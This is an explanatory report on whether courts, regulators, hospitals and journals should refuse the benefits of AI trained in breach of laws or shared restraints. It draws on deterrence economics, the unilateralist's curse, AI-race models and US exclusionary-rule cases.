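# Should institutions refuse the benefits of AI developed unilaterally or unlawfully?

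## What does it mean to refuse the benefits of AI built in breach of the rules?

The question of refusal arises when a developer breaks a rule, or overrides a restraint that others are keeping, and produces something useful. Governments, courts, companies, hospitals and journals then have to decide whether to accept the benefits. Institutions already face similar choices outside AI. Some courts exclude evidence that the police obtained by an unlawful search, and states decline to recognise annexed territory. AI complicates the decision because a model that its developer had no right to train can keep producing new benefits. It can design one drug this year and another the next, long after the developer has closed.

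In a hypothetical case, a country sets a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, and a laboratory secretly exceeds it. The laboratory's model designs a drug for a disease that had no good treatment, and ordinary clinical trials show that the drug works. After the breach is discovered, a court dissolves the laboratory, and a regulator takes custody of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The regulator could delete the weights or run the model again, perhaps to find more drugs, but patients are waiting for the first drug in either case.

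The limit in this story resembles ones that researchers have proposed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that name a number set the prohibition anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of beneficial AI capabilities as a drawback of their treaty. The drug is one such benefit, but in this story somebody produced it anyway.

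Real disputes already have some of this structure. In July 2026 a US judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement under which the AI company Anthropic pays authors about $3,000 a book for training its Claude chatbot on pirated copies, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). A Reuters review of more than 300 documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that Chinese developers are using the output of leading American models to train rivals. The US government accuses Chinese firms of copying American companies' models by this method, known as distillation. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy already in bankruptcy, to destroy the algorithms it had derived from deceptively collected Facebook data.

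### Unlawful and unilateral development

Unlawful development means building AI in breach of a binding law, licence, court order or treaty. Unilateral development means building it alone against the judgement or restraint of others, whether or not a law forbids it. In this report, "the violator" is a developer who does either. A project can be both unlawful and unilateral, and which label applies can depend on the country. If a laboratory's country never joined a treaty limiting AI training, the laboratory's work doesn't breach that treaty, but it is still unilateral because it overrides the restraint of the countries that did join.

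Unlawful development is easier to judge than unilateral development, which often has no numerical limit. The laboratory in the drug case could have looked up the statute's limit on the size of a training run before it started, and an investigator can compare the laboratory's run with that limit.

The standard argument for worrying about it anyway comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that N developers could each launch a project, and that each makes its own honest estimate of the project's value to the world. The estimates contain independent random errors, and each developer goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, each developer has some probability p of getting the sign wrong, and the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

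1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a project's true value is −1 and developers' errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each developer has about a 16% chance of launching it. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four developers and about 58% with five. This happens even though no developer in the model is greedy or biased, because the decision falls to the most optimistic one. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for instance by deferring to existing laws and customs or to a majority vote.

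This gives a developer a reason for restraint beforehand, but it gives an institution much less guidance about what to do with the product afterwards. Fairness normally requires that people can find out the rule before anyone holds a breach against them, and a unilateral developer may have had nothing to consult except the disapproval of its peers. It is also unclear how many peers have to object. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the relevant group is everyone able to launch the project, everyone competent to assess it, or everyone it would affect.

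Some shared restraints give notice even though they aren't law. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. A biologist who ignored the agreement would have broken no law, but she could hardly have claimed not to know about it. Likewise, an AI developer who ignores a signed and specific moratorium can hardly claim ignorance, though one who ignores a general mood of caution could.

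Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that conforming to their principle would have done net good in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his cleared colleagues presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, which is plausible but hard to check. Once the drug has passed its trials, an institution also knows far more about its value than the developer did at the start. This doesn't show that the original gamble was sensible, but the curse is about acting on noisy estimates, so it gives an institution little reason to reject the drug itself.

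So refusal is harder to justify for unilateral development than for unlawful development, and how much harder depends on how explicit the restraint was.

### Six forms of refusal

Here, refusal means an institution's decision to turn down what a violation produced or to deny it standing. Refusal takes several forms, and no single institution controls all of them.

| Form of refusal | Who controls it | In the drug case |
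|---|---|---|
| Not using | Hospitals, doctors, companies, whoever holds the weights | Doctors do not prescribe the drug, or the regulator does not run the model |
| Not buying | Public purchasers, insurers, private customers | The health service does not pay for the drug |
| Not approving | Product regulators | The medicines agency keeps the drug off the market |
| Not publishing | Journals and conferences | Editors reject the paper describing the drug |
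| Not recognising ownership | Patent offices and courts | Nobody can enforce a patent on the drug |
| Deleting | Courts and enforcement agencies | The regulator wipes the weights |

If an AI built in breach of the rules designs a drug, different ways of refusing the benefits have very different effects on patients. If the medicines agency withholds approval, patients lose the drug. If a court declines to enforce the patent, they keep it and probably pay less for it. Deleting the model's weights doesn't affect that drug, but it gives up any others the model might have designed.

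In the United States, at least, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most direct power over the drug but little legal room to refuse it. eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA* lists twenty grounds on which the FDA may refuse a new drug application. Several concern whether the evidence shows the drug to be safe and effective. Another covers trials that broke the rules on informed consent or ethics review in a way that left participants without adequate protection. Under American law, then, a wrong committed while producing the evidence can already count against a drug that works. But no ground mentions a molecule that came out of an illegally trained model. The FDA might still be able to refuse the drug if the laboratory lied, since an untrue statement of a material fact is also a ground, and a company hiding an illegal training run may well have made one.

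Medical journals are in a similar position. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964) is the main international statement of research ethics for doctors. Its 2024 revision states that reports of research that departs from its principles "should not be accepted for publication". Those principles protect the people who take part in studies. If researchers treated the participants in the drug's trials properly, the Declaration gives an editor no clear reason to reject the paper because of how the model was trained.

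Courts have gone further in disputes over ownership. Justia's *Gilead Sciences, Inc. v. Merck & Co., Inc* (2018) summarises a case about hepatitis C drugs in which a US appeals court upheld a ruling that barred the drug company Merck from asserting its patents against Gilead. Winkler, Specht and Ferrill (2018) explain in *Federal Circuit Affirms District Court Decision Finding Unclean Hands* that a Merck patent agent joined a confidential call about the compound with the firm that Gilead later took over, then used what he learned to narrow the claims in a pending Merck application. Merck lost a $200 million jury award. The ruling denied Merck a claim on the medicine without taking anything away from patients.

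Copyright law has a partial version of the same idea. The statute in govinfo's *Subject matter of copyright* denies protection to any part of a work that uses someone else's copyrighted material unlawfully. According to the legislative note reproduced by Justia, this stops an infringer from benefiting through copyright while preserving protection for the other parts. An institution can evidently refuse the part of something that a violation produced and accept the rest, if it can tell them apart. It probably can't separate them in a drug whose whole structure came from the model.

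Deleting the model is the most drastic form of refusal and the hardest to reverse. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out that this power also covers articles "by means of which" such copies can be reproduced. A model able to generate infringing text might therefore be covered even if it is not itself a copy. This power comes from copyright law, so a regulator who wanted to destroy a model because its training run was too large would need authority from the law that set the limit. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) argues for graded remedies, including targeted injunctions, rather than one categorical rule.

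### Five reasons for refusing

The first reason people give for refusing is deterrence. If institutions refuse what a violation produces, developers gain less by breaking the rules, so fewer will try. Specific deterrence discourages the same violator from doing it again, while general deterrence discourages others from doing the same. In the drug case, the laboratory no longer exists, so refusing the drug could deter only other developers who are watching.

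Four more reasons do not depend on anybody's future behaviour, or at any rate not so directly.

- Avoiding complicity: a hospital or company that profits from a wrong may come to share in it.
- Institutional integrity: a body that exists to uphold the rules should not lend its authority to someone who gained by breaking them. The ruling against Merck fits here, since it rested on "unclean hands", a doctrine that lets a court withhold its help from a party that misbehaved in the very matter it brings.
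- Restoring victims' position: refusal can help put the people whom the violation wronged back where they would otherwise have been.
- Denying legitimacy: refusal withholds the acceptance that would gradually turn a breach into a settled and respectable fact.

How much each of these matters depends on the violation. Restoration makes good sense for pirated books, whose authors can be identified and contacted. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that no later fix can cure unlawful training, just as returning stolen goods doesn't undo the theft, and that remedies may have to take away the developer's gains and sometimes extend to the model itself. But they assume that unauthorised training infringes copyright. The judge who first handled the Anthropic case held that the training did not infringe, and found fault only with how the company had acquired the books.

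The victims of an oversized training run are much harder to identify. Competitors who obeyed the limit lost ground, and the public bore a risk it never agreed to. If Anyone Builds It's *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* raises the second complaint against anyone who would gamble on a superintelligence to cure diseases, objecting that nobody has asked the sick, their families or their countrymen whether they consent. The complaint is serious, but refusing the drug after the gamble has succeeded does not change the fact that people were put at risk without their consent.

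### Why safety is a separate question

Unlike those five reasons, which concern how the model came to exist, the safety reason concerns what the model might do. A system built outside oversight may be dangerous because nobody independent checked it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents an extreme version of this concern. It treats a superintelligence built in defiance of a treaty as a threat to every life on Earth, one that might justify military force. On that view, there is no benefit for anyone to refuse, and questions about complicity or deterring the next developer hardly arise.

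However, a model can be harmless even if its training broke the rules, or dangerous even if its training was lawful. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit on training computation for their proposed treaty because, they write, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models whose weights anyone can download, took about four and five times the computation the treaty would allow, respectively.

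The drug and the weights also raise different safety questions. Clinical trials can establish whether the drug is safe to take, but not whether the model is safe to run. A regulator could have strong safety reasons never to run the model again and no safety reason to keep the drug from patients. If inspectors then cleared the model too, any remaining case for refusal would have to rest on the other five reasons.

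## How could refusal deter the next developer?

Refusal comes after a breach, so it can deter only the next developer. It can do so only if that developer expects institutions to refuse and cares about what they would turn down. Deterrence therefore depends largely on what the developer wants from the AI.

### The developer's calculation

The modern economics of law enforcement began with Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974). Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. A laboratory deciding whether to exceed a legal limit on training computation can make the same comparison.

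Let L be the value of the lawful route, perhaps a smaller model that stays under the limit. Breaking the rule would bring a gain of V. With probability p somebody discovers the breach, and the laboratory then pays F, the penalty that the authorities can actually collect. Once they know of the breach, institutions refuse the model's products with probability r. Their refusal takes away only s, the share of the gain that depends on their acceptance. The laboratory breaks the rule if

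V(1 − p·r·s) − p·F > L.

Suppose that V, L and F are $100 million, $60 million and $20 million, and that p = 0.5. If institutions never refuse, the breach is worth 100 − 10 = $90 million, and the laboratory goes ahead. If they always refuse and 90% of the gain depends on them, the breach is worth 100 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) − 10 = $45 million, which is less than the $60 million from obeying, so the laboratory does better to obey. But if only 30% of the gain depends on them, the breach is still worth $75 million, and refusal does not deter the laboratory.

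Refusal can deter a breach without being certain. At s = 0.9, the breach is worth 90 − 45r, which drops below 60 once the probability of refusal, r, is above about 0.67. At s = 0.3, even certain refusal is enough only if the chance of discovery also rises above 80%.

Rearranging the formula shows that the laboratory obeys if V − L is less than p(F + r·s·V). Refusal therefore works like an additional fine of r·s·V that nobody has to collect. If refusal is certain and s = 0.9, this fine is 90, more than four times the fine of 20 that the authorities can collect.

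Refusal also makes detection more valuable. If p rises by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.55, the violator's expected loss rises by 5.5 when refusal is certain and s = 0.9, but by only 1 without refusal. Raising F by a tenth adds 1 in either case. Fluet and Mungan describe a similar result by Mungan and Klick (2014), in which offenders who may have to forfeit their gains on conviction can respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, even if they are not risk-seeking.

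It is easy to overestimate r when many institutions decide separately. Suppose five countries' health services could each buy a drug that the model designed, and selling to any one of them would preserve most of the developer's gain. If each refuses 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five refuse only 59% of the time, which is below the 67% needed for deterrence.

Delay also reduces s, since refusal doesn't take back money that the laboratory has already made. A company that sells its drug for ten years before anyone finds the training records would lose little from refusal.

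Refusal works poorly on developers with bad alternatives, too. It can take away the gains from a breach, but beyond that the developer loses only the money spent on the training run. Refusal deters mainly because a developer who breaches gives up L, the value of the lawful route. A failing laboratory whose lawful route is worth only 20 still does better by breaching if a breach is worth 45 when refusal is certain.

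### When refusal adds something to a fine

If refusal works like a fine, it isn't clear why institutions should refuse the benefits rather than fine developers more. In the example, a collectible fine above 80 would deter the laboratory without any refusal. Becker prefers fines wherever they are feasible, because a fine only moves money from the offender to everyone else, while prison requires guards and buildings and takes up the prisoner's time. Keeping an effective drug off the market is wasteful in the way prison is, and for a common disease it could be far more wasteful. Declining to enforce the drug's patent is closer to a fine, since patients still get the drug.

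Polinsky and Shavell's *Law, Public Enforcement of* (2008) gives the standard formula for the size of a fine, which is the harm divided by the chance of detection. If a breach does $1 billion of harm and the authorities detect half of such breaches, the fine should be $2 billion. Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining offenders up to their entire wealth before turning to imprisonment. The same reasoning suggests that institutions should reject a useful product only when they can't collect a large enough fine.

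Developers may often be unable to pay for all the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms in this position. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either way he loses everything. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. AI developers vary greatly in how much they can pay. Anthropic could agree to a $1.5 billion settlement, whereas Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt. For a bankrupt company, the penalty F is close to zero, whatever maximum the statute sets.

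Regulators can ease the problem by penalising the dangerous act instead of waiting for harm. Shavell (2003) points out in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* that if an act has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm, a penalty of $100 is enough when it is certain to be imposed. The offender therefore needs fewer assets for the threat to work. But this doesn't help much with the worst risks. If a training run had a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and inspectors caught half of all such runs, the right fine would be $20 billion. Shavell (1985) explains in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that the fine needed to deter an act rises with the chance of escape and the private gain, and both could easily be high for a secret training run.

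Refusal has an advantage over fines in these cases because it withholds gains the violator doesn't yet have. It also works on a foreign developer with no local assets, since a hospital can decline to buy the developer's drug without anyone having to collect money abroad.

If the violator is selling a drug within a court's jurisdiction, though, a fine is a serious alternative to refusal. Becker suggests letting offenders pay fines in instalments. A levy on the drug's future sales would do this, and it could take the violator's profit while letting patients keep using the drug.

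Shavell's 1986 paper considers other ways to deal with violators who can't pay: compulsory insurance, minimum assets, liability for parent companies and owners, direct safety regulation and criminal penalties. More recently, *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey 2026) models firms whose members can't pay a regulator's penalties. A laboratory training in secret would presumably skip compulsory insurance, but it would find it harder to avoid a criminal law that applies to its executives personally. Imprisoning a few executives also harms society much less than withholding a drug that would save thousands of people.

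Refusal is also harder to match to the harm than a fine. It takes r·s·V from the violator, so the violator with the most valuable product loses the most, even though another may have taken a greater risk. Shavell (2003) identifies a related weakness in penalties equal to the wrongdoer's gain, which are only just large enough to deter. If an act brings the wrongdoer $1,000 and does $1 million of harm, and a court underestimates the gain and sets the penalty at $950, the wrongdoer still comes out $50 ahead. Refusal doesn't require a court to estimate the gain, but it rarely takes away the whole gain.

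If refusal is all or nothing, it may encourage larger breaches. Polinsky and Shavell discuss marginal deterrence, which means giving offenders a reason to choose the less harmful of two offences. A kidnapper, for example, needs some reason not to kill the victim as well. A laboratory that has gone 1% over the computation limit and already expects institutions to reject everything has no such reason to stop there, and might use a hundred times the limit if that would make a more capable model.

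Polinsky and Shavell show that mistakenly punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence, just as letting off the guilty does, because it makes obeying the law less worthwhile. Suppose institutions wrongly refuse one lawful product in six, and a lawful developer's whole gain depends on their acceptance. L then falls from 60 to 50. At s = 0.9, institutions would have to refuse about 89% of unlawful products, up from 67%, to keep deterring the laboratory.

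### Profit, strategic advantage and good intentions

The most important number in the formula is probably s, which depends on why the developer is tempted to break the rule. The table keeps the earlier values of V, L, F and p and assumes refusal is certain. The values of s are invented for illustration. The lawful route is worth 60, so refusal deters the developer in the rows where breaking the rule is worth less than 60.

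| Violator | What the violator wants | s | Value of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company | Sales to hospitals | 0.9 | 45 |
| Trading firm | Profits from its own investments | 0.3 | 75 |
| State | Military advantage | 0.05 | 87.5 |
| Medical charity | Treatment for patients | 1 | 40 |

Whether refusal deters violators who want profit depends largely on who their customers are. A drug company needs a regulator's approval and usually needs insurers or health services to pay, but a trading firm can use an unlawful model internally without needing anyone else to accept it. Similarly, if a Chinese developer trains on the output of American models and sells mainly to Chinese customers, refusal by American institutions affects only a small part of its gain.

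Refusal would do little to deter a state that wants an AI for code-breaking or weapons design. The state would use the AI itself, so it wouldn't need a patent, a journal article or a foreign regulator's approval.

Rivalry can also make the lawful route look worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, each deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. In some conditions both find it rational to pause, while in others both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears that the other will race ahead while it waits. That fear lowers L, and a promise by hospitals and journals to reject the winner's products does little to relieve it. Inspections that showed each state the other had paused would do more.

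Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a bleaker model of a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. In the model, the system costs I to build and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first side to deploy it takes the whole prize V. If it is unsafe, a catastrophe follows and each side loses D. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D, so leading is better whenever πV is greater than I. Even an enormous D doesn't slow the race, because the follower suffers the same loss as the leader.

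A penalty that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out in this way. Tan proposes making developers liable for damage and sharing the prize. Refusal could have a similar effect if the prize depended on other people's acceptance. But in Tan's model, the prize is dominance over the rival, which doesn't require anyone's acceptance.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that one side's waiting does not reduce the risk from the other. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the period before a race has begun, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. In both models, the outcome depends on how large a strategic advantage the winner gains, and refusing a drug or a scientific paper barely changes that.

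Refusal looks most effective against developers who mean well. If a charity breaks the computation limit because it wants patients to have a new drug, and no hospital will prescribe the drug, the charity has failed completely. A fine might worry it less, since people who break rules to help others may be willing to pay. But the charity may doubt that institutions would turn away a working drug while patients wait, in which case it will put r well below 1.

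Some well-meaning developers also have another goal, which is to keep a less careful rival from getting there first. Tan shows how this changes the comparison. If a developer thinks its own system is safe with probability π<sub>self</sub> and its rival's with probability π<sub>rival</sub>, going first is better than following by

π<sub>self</sub>V − I + D(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose the prize is worth 100, building the system costs 20, and a catastrophe would cost 1,000. The developer puts its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 80%. The expected prize minus costs is 70, and the saviour premium is 100. Even if refusal destroyed the entire prize, the developer would still see an advantage of 80 in going first. Tan reads public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as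 examples of this reasoning.

So refusal should work well on a developer that wants the world to use its drug and badly on one that thinks it is saving the world from somebody else's AI, though the same laboratory may have both motives.

### Does the unilateralist's curse justify refusing lawful work?

Well-meaning developers are also the ones subject to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic developer decides whether a project is launched. If five actors each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty actors, it is 88%.

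These actors may not be breaking any law, but institutions could still refuse the results of their work in the hope of making the next optimistic developer more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious such actors ought to be. In their example, the true values of projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each actor's estimate contains an error of the same typical size. If two actors could launch a project, each should do so only when its own estimate is above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. The prospect of refusal might raise developers' thresholds, because only a very promising project would still look worthwhile.

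One objection is that refusal would also discourage good projects. How serious this is depends on how many actors could launch the same project. The next table compares a harmful project, with a true value of −1, to a good one, with a true value of +1, using errors of the same size.

| Who could launch it, and when they do | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One actor, on any positive estimate | 16% | 84% |
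| One actor, on an estimate above 1 | 2% | 50% |
| Five actors, on any positive estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| Five actors, on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |

With five independent actors, extra caution prevents most harmful launches but very few good ones, because someone will probably still launch a good project. With only one actor, extra caution also prevents a large share of the good launches. The objection is therefore strongest when a single laboratory is far ahead of the others. It is also stronger if all the laboratories share the same doubts, because five actors who make the same mistakes behave more like one.

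Even where more caution would help, using refusal to encourage it would mean giving up benefits. A well-meaning developer expects its project to turn out well, so a threat to refuse only harmful results won't deter it. Institutions would have to threaten to refuse good results too, and sometimes carry out the threat.

They may also have less need to. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but points out that society already has ways of catching bad projects. He imagines a researcher who uses a computer to find a promising malaria drug, but also sees signs of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to find such problems. A drug designed by a lawful but unilateral AI project has to go through those stages too, so the same reasoning applies.

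Armstrong thinks that the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. That supports controls on building and running the model much more than it supports refusal afterwards, especially if the damage is permanent. Bostrom and colleagues mention Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 and started a plague of them. Austin wanted a touch of home and "a spot of hunting", and s was roughly zero in his case because he could have both without any institution's approval.

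History also offers examples of good unilateral projects. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* names Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that mavericks already face plenty of discouragement, from tribal loyalty to lost funding. Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, is an awkward example for supporters of refusal because many of his colleagues rejected his results, and their patients kept dying of infections that handwashing could have prevented.

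Bostrom and colleagues reply that scholars of past ages may have been far too deferential, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Science now rewards originality and being first, which may have weakened that deference, leaving less to offset the curse. This seems plausible for AI companies, which compete hard to be first, but it is a guess about culture, and nobody has measured it.

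Some unilateral work is worth encouraging. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a "flipside" of the curse, because if one state finds a way to make advanced AI reliably pursue what people intend (the alignment problem) and shares it, other states will probably adopt it. It would be absurd for them to refuse such a method because its inventor hadn't waited for permission.

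The case for refusing lawful work is strongest when countries' laws differ. A developer who obeys every law that applies to it has arguably shown the deference needed to avoid the curse. But Bostrom and colleagues note that national laws can recreate the problem between countries, because the country most optimistic about a project is the most likely to allow it. A laboratory could move there to escape a limit that every other country keeps. If the other countries announced beforehand that they wouldn't buy what such a laboratory made, they would give it fair warning and less reason to move.

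They would do better to decide this together. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council. If five regulators could each block a good drug, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it unacceptable, the chance that at least one would block it is again 41%. A majority vote that bound all five would cut that chance to about 1%. It would also solve the problem with the five health services, where the developer needed only one willing buyer.

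## What do courts' rules against unlawfully obtained evidence show?

For more than a century, American courts have applied an exclusionary rule, which bars prosecutors from using evidence that the police obtained unlawfully, even if it would prove the defendant's guilt. A confession that the police beat out of a suspect may be false, but evidence from an illegal search is just as reliable as evidence from a legal one, as Oaks (1970) points out in *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure*. Excluding that evidence is therefore like refusing the drug, since both mean giving up something that works.

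### From judicial integrity to deterrence

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but it contains no rule for evidence obtained through them. The Supreme Court first excluded such evidence from federal trials in *Weeks v. United States* (1914). In *Silverthorne Lumber Co., Inc. v. United States* (1920), it had to decide how far the exclusion went. Federal officers had arrested the company's owners at home and, while holding them, taken every document from the company's office without any authority. A judge ordered the government to return the originals, but prosecutors had already photographed them. They used what they had learned to draft a new indictment, then subpoenaed the originals.

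In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that evidence acquired in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all". He reasoned that if the government could study stolen papers and then ask for them properly, the Fourth Amendment would be only a form of words. According to Landynski, Justice Felix Frankfurter later named this doctrine the "fruit of the poisonous tree".

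*Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) extended the exclusionary rule to state courts. Cleveland police had forced their way into Dollree Mapp's house while looking for a bombing suspect, and the state prosecuted her for obscene material they found there. *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) applied the poisonous-tree doctrine to spoken words. Narcotics agents broke into James Wah Toy's home without adequate grounds, Toy told them about another man, and that man handed over heroin. The Court excluded both Toy's statements and the heroin from the case against him.

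One justification for excluding such evidence was judicial integrity, the idea that a court which uses the proceeds of a crime takes part in it. Holmes, dissenting in a 1928 wiretapping case, thought it better for some criminals to escape than for the government to play an "ignoble part". Justice Louis Brandeis added that a government which breaks the law breeds contempt for it. Holmes's version doesn't depend on anyone's future behaviour, so it would apply equally if the officer who made the illegal search had died the next day.

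Oaks doubted that courts had decided many cases on the basis of judicial integrity. He noted that American courts were willing to try defendants whom officials had kidnapped, and a court that does this surely benefits from a wrong as much as one that admits a stolen letter as evidence. English and Canadian courts at the time usually admitted illegally obtained evidence, and he saw no sign that this had harmed their reputation.

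Deterrence gradually replaced integrity as the main justification for excluding such evidence. In *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Mapp* to convictions that were already final, because releasing those prisoners couldn't deter searches the police had already made. In *United States v. Calandra* (1974), it allowed a grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, to question a witness about illegally seized records. The Court reasoned that exclusion at that stage would deter little and would seriously impede the grand jury's work (quoted in Pizzi, 2013).

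Two years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Janis* (1976), the majority held that integrity mainly requires courts not to commit or encourage violations. The majority reasoned that, because a search is over by the time the evidence reaches court, whether admitting the evidence encourages violations is essentially the same question as whether excluding it deters them. A law-review comment on the case is titled *Judicial Integrity Rationale for the Exclusionary Rule Rejected*, but the opinion kept integrity as a "subordinate" factor.

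This reasoning seems too quick. Someone who refuses to buy a stolen bicycle because he wants no part in the theft still has that reason even if the thief never learns of his refusal. The majority could treat the two arguments as one only by defining integrity in terms of encouragement. In dissent, Justice William Brennan still regarded exclusion as an inherent part of the Fourth Amendment.

Once exclusion depended on deterrence, courts could consider an exception in any case where deterrence looked weak. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Alberto Leon* (1984), police had reasonably relied on a warrant that a magistrate should not have issued. The Court admitted the evidence because the mistake was the magistrate's and there was no police misconduct to deter.

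In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), police with a valid warrant announced themselves but waited only a few seconds before going in. The Supreme Court admitted the drugs and the gun they found, partly because lawsuits and internal discipline could also deter such entries. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an Alabama officer arrested a man on a warrant that the neighbouring county had withdrawn months earlier but left in its database. The Court admitted the evidence from that arrest too. It reserved exclusion for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or for recurring negligence.

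An AI regulator could borrow the distinction in *Herring* between deliberate violations and isolated mistakes. Institutions would refuse the benefits of AI from a laboratory that hid an oversized training run, but a laboratory that miscounted its computation once would only be fined. Hospitals would then not have to give up a drug because of a clerical error.

### Three limits on exclusion

Courts admit some evidence connected with a breach of the law by the police, even when the breach was deliberate. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the Supreme Court said that exclusion should leave the police in the same position as if they had obeyed the law, rather than a worse one.

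The first limit on excluding evidence applies when the evidence also has an independent, lawful source. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse, saw bales of marijuana and left. They then got a warrant without telling the magistrate about the first entry, and returned to search the warehouse. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use the bales if the second search was wholly independent of the first. It sent the case back to determine whether the agents would have sought a warrant if they had never looked inside.

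Inevitable discovery covers evidence that the police would eventually have found lawfully. In *Nix*, the standard example, police in Iowa got Robert Williams to reveal, without his lawyer present, the location of the body of a ten-year-old girl he had killed. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area and getting closer. The Court admitted evidence about the body because prosecutors had shown that the searchers would have found the body anyway.

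Attenuation means that the link between the wrong and the evidence is too remote to justify excluding the evidence. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), a detective stopped a man without adequate grounds, found an old warrant for his arrest over a traffic offence, arrested him on it and found drugs. The Court weighed how much time had passed, whether anything had intervened, and how flagrant the misconduct was. It voted five to three to admit the drugs. Only minutes had passed, but the warrant predated the stop and was unrelated to it, and the majority saw the stop as an honest mistake. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the ruling would encourage police to stop people without grounds in the hope that some had outstanding warrants.

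Kagan's objection applies to exceptions generally. A violator who knows about an exception beforehand can plan to use it, so the rule doesn't deter them much.

### When somebody else did the wrong

In most of these cases, the government that broke the law also wanted to use the result. A hospital considering the drug is in a different position because it had nothing to do with the training run, and the same is true of most institutions that will have to decide about a tainted AI. American courts have usually admitted evidence when the party using it had no part in breaking the law to get it.

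The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). An energy company dismissed J. C. McDowell, one of its managers, for alleged fraud and put detectives in charge of his Pittsburgh office. While they were there, someone blew open two safes and forced open his desk. The company shipped his papers to New York and later gave the Justice Department an incriminating letter. Although no federal official had known about the break-in, the trial judge ordered the papers returned because he thought the government should not use stolen property for any purpose once the owner had asked for it back.

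The Supreme Court reversed that order. The majority held that the Fourth Amendment restrains only governments and that McDowell could still seek redress from the people who had robbed him. Brandeis dissented, and Holmes joined him, even though Holmes had distinguished the government's own wrong from "the wrongful act of a stranger" in *Silverthorne*. Brandeis accepted that the Constitution might not require the government to return the papers, but he thought respect for law would suffer if officials enforced it by "means which shock the common man's sense of decency and fair play". *Burdeau* remains in use, and Syfert's *Burdeau v. McDowell*, an automated citation list, includes a 2025 federal decision that relied on the case.

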